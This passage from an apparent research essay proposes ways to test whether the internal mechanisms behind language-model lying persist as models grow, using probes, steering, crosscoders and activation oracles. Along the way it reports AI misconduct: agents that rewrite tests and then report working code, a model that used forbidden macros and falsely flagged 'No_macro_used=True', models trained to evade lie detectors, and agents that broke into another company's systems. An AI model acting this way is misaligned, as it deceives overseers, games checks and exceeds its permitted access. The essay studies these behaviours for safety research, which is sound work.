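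They then replaced the heads' activations on the deceptive committing sentence with activations from an honest alternative. Patching 0.8% to 8.3% of heads, selected on the card game, made the deceptive sentence 31% to 77% less likely in the other four settings. Patching random heads usually had an effect below 15%.

This is good evidence that a few heads matter for deception in several settings, but it doesn't show what each head computes or how one passes information to the next. The labels are also imperfect. In a maze game, any advice that doesn't follow a shortest route counts as deceptive, even if the model is just bad at solving mazes.

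Standard circuit methods suit prompts that differ in a word or two and have a one-word answer. In this study, the reasoning averaged 43 to 70 sentences, and a deceptive plan can be worded in many ways. The model's earlier sentences also affect what it writes next, so a circuit for predicting one token would leave out the part of the mechanism that runs through that text.

Patching a single sentence could also account for less of a larger model's deception. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 58% of deceptive answers had a clear point of commitment, but only 26% did in the 14-billion-parameter model. The larger model may commit more gradually, or at points that the search missed.

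Skilled lying also requires keeping track of what the listener knows, but none of these four causal studies changes only that knowledge. If some heads do this tracking, these experiments could not distinguish them from heads that recall the truth or follow the instruction to lie.

The smallest and largest models each pose a practical problem. The floor problem applies to the smallest models, since Pythia-70M never learned even the John and Mary task. For models with 32 billion parameters or more, Pandey did not patch heads one at a time because a single sweep would have taken more than 50 GPU-hours per model, even with short prompts.

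## What study could tell whether deception mechanisms persist with scale?

A study could get several models from one family to tell the same kinds of lie, find what inside the weaker models predicts or causes the lies, translate it into the stronger models, and test whether it has the same effects there. Researchers have already tried most of these steps separately. With today's open models, the study could give a fairly clear answer for lies told on instruction, but not yet for skilled lies that a model tells in pursuit of its own goals, because researchers have too few verified examples of those.

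### Choosing the models

The study needs models of several sizes as well as checkpoints from their training, and no open family is ideal for both.

| Family | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) | Checkpoints from pretraining and later stages | Only two sizes |
| Apertus (8 and 70 billion) | Pretraining checkpoints and a wider gap in size | Only two sizes |
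| Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion, plus larger mixture-of-experts models) | Many sizes with one tokenizer | No public pretraining checkpoints |
| Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) | Many sizes, many checkpoints and some repeated seeds | Too weak to lie well |

OLMo 3 is probably the best starting point, since Huang and Cai have already used its checkpoints to follow sycophancy through training. But it has only two sizes, too few to tell a gradual change from an abrupt one. Researchers could compare model sizes in Qwen3 and training checkpoints in OLMo 3, then see whether the results agree.

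Checkpoints also help separate the effects of model size and skill at lying. Suppose an early post-training checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo model lies about as convincingly as the finished 7-billion-parameter model. If a lie direction transfers well between these two but poorly to the finished 32-billion-parameter model, the change came with skill, or with the training that produced it. If the direction transfers poorly between the first two models, size is the more likely cause.

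This requires a measure of skill that doesn't depend on a lie detector. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest testing detectors in two-player games where lying sometimes helps a player win. The same games could measure skill if every model played against the same listener and was scored by the share of its false statements that the listener believed. Because of the floor problem, researchers would have to leave out any model that can't follow the game.

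### Getting comparable lies

Different models may produce different kinds of lies in response to the same prompt. Smith and colleagues showed several Google models the system prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, and asked whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Larger and newer models generally judged most of them unconvincing, while Gemma 3 27B judged them much more plausible. A small model might therefore be deceiving someone while a large one treats the task as writing fiction, and this alone could explain a difference between their activations.

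Researchers could ask each model to rate how plausible the prompts are and keep only those that every model rates about as highly as real ones. This check is imperfect because the question itself may draw the model's attention to signs that a prompt is artificial.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing, but when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it readily stopped. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was not a lie. The study should therefore check what each model believes under each prompt, ideally with tasks that depend on the belief, as Cooney and colleagues did for their model organisms.

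The hardest part is establishing why the model lies. Smith and colleagues distinguish conditioned deception, a learned response to a cue, from tactical deception, which depends on how the deceiver expects to affect someone else's beliefs. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside. If the dog keeps whining when its owner clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests a learned habit.

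The equivalent test for a language model is to change only what the listener knows. In the factory example, the prompt could add that the inspector has already seen the injury report. A model that hides the injury to mislead the inspector should now usually admit it, whereas a model that hides it by reflex would keep doing so. If the large model changes its answer and the small one doesn't, they are not telling the same kind of lie, even if their replies were identical before. Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to use separate, special-purpose mechanisms by default. This would favour the change hypothesis, but there is no direct evidence for it so far.

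The study should include instructed lies, spontaneous lies, omissions and false denials of knowledge. Researchers would train each probe on some of these and test it on the others within the same model before translating it to another model. A probe that fails this test hasn't detected anything general enough to follow across sizes. It is also possible that the model has no general deception feature. Smith and colleagues compare this possibility to a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. The program needs no internal feature for discovered attacks, because its search through possible moves can produce each one separately.

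### Fixing the predictions in advance

Researchers would fit the maps between models on neutral text and then leave them unchanged. For each pair of models, they would measure how much of a probe's above-chance performance survives translation:

*R* = (AUROC of translated probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of target model's own probe − 0.5)

They would then divide *R* for lies by *R* for an unrelated concept, such as the sentiment of a review. This ratio, *Q*, corrects for a poor map, since a poor map should lower both values.

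Suppose the large model's own lie probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and the translated one has 0.78. Then *R* is 0.28/0.40 = 0.70. If the large model's own sentiment probe has an AUROC of 0.95 and the translated one has 0.905, *R* for sentiment is 0.405/0.45 = 0.90, and *Q* is 0.70/0.90 = 0.78. If *Q* is 0.80 between two models of the same size, the difference in size accounts for only 0.02 of the apparent loss of 0.22.

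The hypotheses then predict different patterns:

| Measurement | Persistence | Gradual change | Abrupt change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Q* as the gap in size grows | Stays near its value for models of equal size | Falls a little with each step up in size | Drops between two neighbouring sizes |
| *Q* across checkpoints | Stays level | Falls slowly | Drops and stays low at several later checkpoints |
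| Steering with the translated direction | Changes lying similarly in every model | Has less effect in each larger model | Stops working after the drop |

The drop has to last for several checkpoints because Wen and colleagues saw behaviour reverse and recover between neighbouring ones. Researchers should also decide beforehand how large a drop counts, using the variation between models of equal size. The fixed thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker chose left most of their results inconclusive.

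A mixed result is quite likely. The translated probe might detect lies at every model size, while steering with its direction explains less of how models lie as they get larger. This would fit larger models keeping the old mechanism and adding steps to it. Researchers should list this outcome as a possibility before they start.

### Controls

| Control | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Random directions, sent through the same map and scaled to the same length | Crediting the lie direction with an effect that any push would have |
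| A translated direction for a concept unrelated to deception, as a ceiling | Blaming a difference in deception for a poor map |
| Lies and honest answers with identical wording | Detecting a phrase such as "I do not know" |
| Prompts of matched length | Detecting that lying prompts are longer |
| Several seeds for every crosscoder and probe | Reporting a feature that appears in only one run |
| Two models of the same size | Mistaking ordinary variation for an effect of scale |

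In Vitenko's steering experiments, translated random directions had the opposite effect to the real one, which shows the value of the first control. Sentiment is a safer choice than truthfulness for the ceiling, because a truthfulness direction may be part of the mechanism for lying. If that part changed with scale, the change would also lower the ceiling, which would hide it.

Researchers can easily give lies and truthful replies identical wording by writing the replies themselves, but then the model only reads lies and doesn't tell them. Yes-or-no questions avoid this problem because the model generates its own answer, and "no" can be a lie in response to one question and the truth in response to another. Longer lies would still need a separate test, because skill at lying may depend on inventing consistent details.

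A suitable pair of equal-sized models is hard to find. The ideal pair would differ only in the random seed, but the copies of Pythia that McCann compared have only 70 million parameters. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B are the same size and can lie well. But they may have been trained on different data, which would make ordinary variation look too large, or one may have started from the other's weights, which would make that variation look too small.

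Any direction or feature that passes the probe test should then go through the same causal tests in both models. Researchers would add it to honest runs and remove it from deceptive ones. Both tests are needed because backup components can hide the effect of removal. Only coherent, plausible lies should count as successes, because the replies in *Rift* show that steering can destroy the right answer without producing a lie. Researchers should also check that accuracy on unrelated questions doesn't change.

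### A screening example

Probes can find only what researchers already have labels for, so the study should also search for new features with a crosscoder. This can produce thousands of candidates. Suppose that a crosscoder flags 6,500 features as exclusive to the larger model and that 10 of them concern deception. A judge model reads descriptions of them all, catches 90% of the deception features and wrongly passes 5% of the rest:

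True hits: 0.90 × 10 = 9

False hits: 0.05 × 6,490 ≈ 325

Only 9 of the 334 hits (2.7%) concern deception. For at least half of the hits to be real, the judge must wrongly pass no more than about 0.14% of the other features.

The number of hits is also little evidence that the larger model has exclusive deception features. If it had none, the judge would still pass about 325, and chance would typically shift that count by about 18 either way. A total of 334 is well within this range.

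Further tests help a lot if their mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. A second test with the same error rates would leave about 8 true hits and 16 false ones, and a third would leave about 7 true hits and 1 false one. But a second judge reading the same descriptions would probably repeat the first one's mistakes, for example by passing features that fire on stories about con artists. The second test should instead check whether the feature fires when the model itself lies, and the third should be causal. The three tests together would still discard nearly 3 of the 10 real features, so a study that found no new mechanism might have discarded one.

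### The shortage of verified lies

Smith and colleagues consider the lack of reliably labelled examples the main bottleneck in research on detecting deception. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. To label a reply as strategic deception, researchers have to know what the model believes and wants, and both are hard to establish.

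The model's written reasoning can show that an answer is deceptive when it states a plan to deceive. But if the labels rely on written plans, any lie without one would be labeled honest. This problem probably grows with capability. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If stronger models write down fewer of their plans, more of their lies will be mislabeled as honest, and a probe could seem to get worse with scale even if only the labels got worse.

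Agents may be a better source of examples, because their actions leave a record that researchers can compare with what they say. An agent that rewrites a test to make its code pass and then reports that the code works has contradicted its own actions. Such cheating, called reward hacking, occurs without researchers implanting it. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies it, along with probes that detect it at scale. Those probes could help researchers collect many real cases. Smith and colleagues also favour studying reward hacking, but warn that much of it may be a learned reflex.

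Labeling intent to deceive remains difficult, as a case from Claude Mythos Preview shows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a training task that prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The false statement is documented, but the evidence that the model meant to mislead a grader comes from a tool that reads its activations. Using a label based on that evidence to prove that activations reveal an intent to deceive would be circular.

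Games can test a lie detector without labels for individual statements. Two equally good players should each win half the time, so if one receives a detector and starts to win more often, the detector must be providing useful information. To test persistence, researchers could build a detector on a small model, translate it to a large one, and give it to the large model's opponent. Smith and colleagues point out two difficulties. The detector may identify who has a reason to lie, such as the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, instead of who is lying. Current models may also struggle to lie without private written reasoning, and a player who could read that reasoning would probably not need a detector.

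The models' training history could also affect the results. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that training with a lie detector can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. If a translated probe failed on a large model trained this way, the training could be the cause.

### Access to the strongest models

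Outside researchers can't run this study on frontier models, because developers keep the weights and checkpoints private. Even investigators of a serious incident may have little access. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the inquiry after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and METR could not query the main model involved. OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't query it either.

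Developers could run the study themselves, and Anthropic already compares snapshots of Claude from different stages of training. A developer could publish *Q* and the steering results for each model size without releasing weights. Outsiders would then have to trust the labels and controls, unless the developer ran the same code on an open-weight model family that others could check.

### Comparing models in words

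Large laboratories are becoming less likely to produce the full circuits that the most demanding comparison needs. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that can be useful immediately or within 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while tools that describe activations in words are proving practical. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

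Some researchers are more optimistic about complete explanations. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that most individual neurons are understandable without a learned dictionary, even in very large models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model to find the neurons behind implanted behaviours. This method could simplify comparisons between checkpoints, but it doesn't extend directly to models of different sizes, because their neurons have no one-to-one match.

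An activation oracle is a language model that other researchers can question about a target model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert an activation *v* at a placeholder token in the oracle's prompt by adding it to the oracle's own activation *h* there:

*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

The prompt then includes a question such as "Is this statement true?" On models trained to hide a secret word, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Setting *v* to the difference between a model's activations and those of its fine-tuned version lets the oracle compare the two. An oracle could identify from an innocuous prompt that one model's fine-tuning had involved risky financial advice. However, dividing by ‖*v*‖ discards the size of the difference, so the oracle can't distinguish a small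 change from a large one.

Comparing different sizes would require an oracle for each model, since Karvonen and colleagues applied each oracle only to the model it was trained on and that model's fine-tuned versions. Training one takes little compute, about 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. Researchers could then ask every oracle the same question about the same lies. But this comparison passes only the shared-label test, as separately trained probes do. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a further problem, which is that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that. It could then recognise a lie much as a reader of the transcript would.

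Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need a question. As in Vitenko's experiment, one network describes an activation in words and a second rebuilds the activation from that description. The networks are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original, and after training they recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. A list in a Hacker News discussion of the release includes public versions for the 12 and 27 billion parameter Gemma 3 models, so researchers could already try the method on two sizes of one model family.

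These autoencoders also let researchers run the same causal test in both models without a map. They could change "knows the statement is false" to "believes the statement is true" in a description from each model, then turn the edit into a steering direction for that model, as Vitenko did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to change a planned rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6 from "rabbit" to "mouse", and it worked about half the time. If the same edit made both Gemma models stop lying, and equally large edits about other subjects did not, that would be decent evidence of a shared effect.

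The descriptions are not reliable enough to compare word by word. They often contain invented details, although their general themes are more accurate, and a claim that recurs over several tokens is more likely to be true. They also depend on the layer. One model was trained to exploit known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Descriptions from just before its middle layer mentioned reward models, but descriptions from two-thirds of the way through mentioned only the individual biases. If researchers chose slightly mismatched layers in two Gemma models, a deception theme could seem to appear or vanish with scale. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that the method can't reveal the algorithm a model uses, so two models could produce a lie in different ways and still have matching descriptions.
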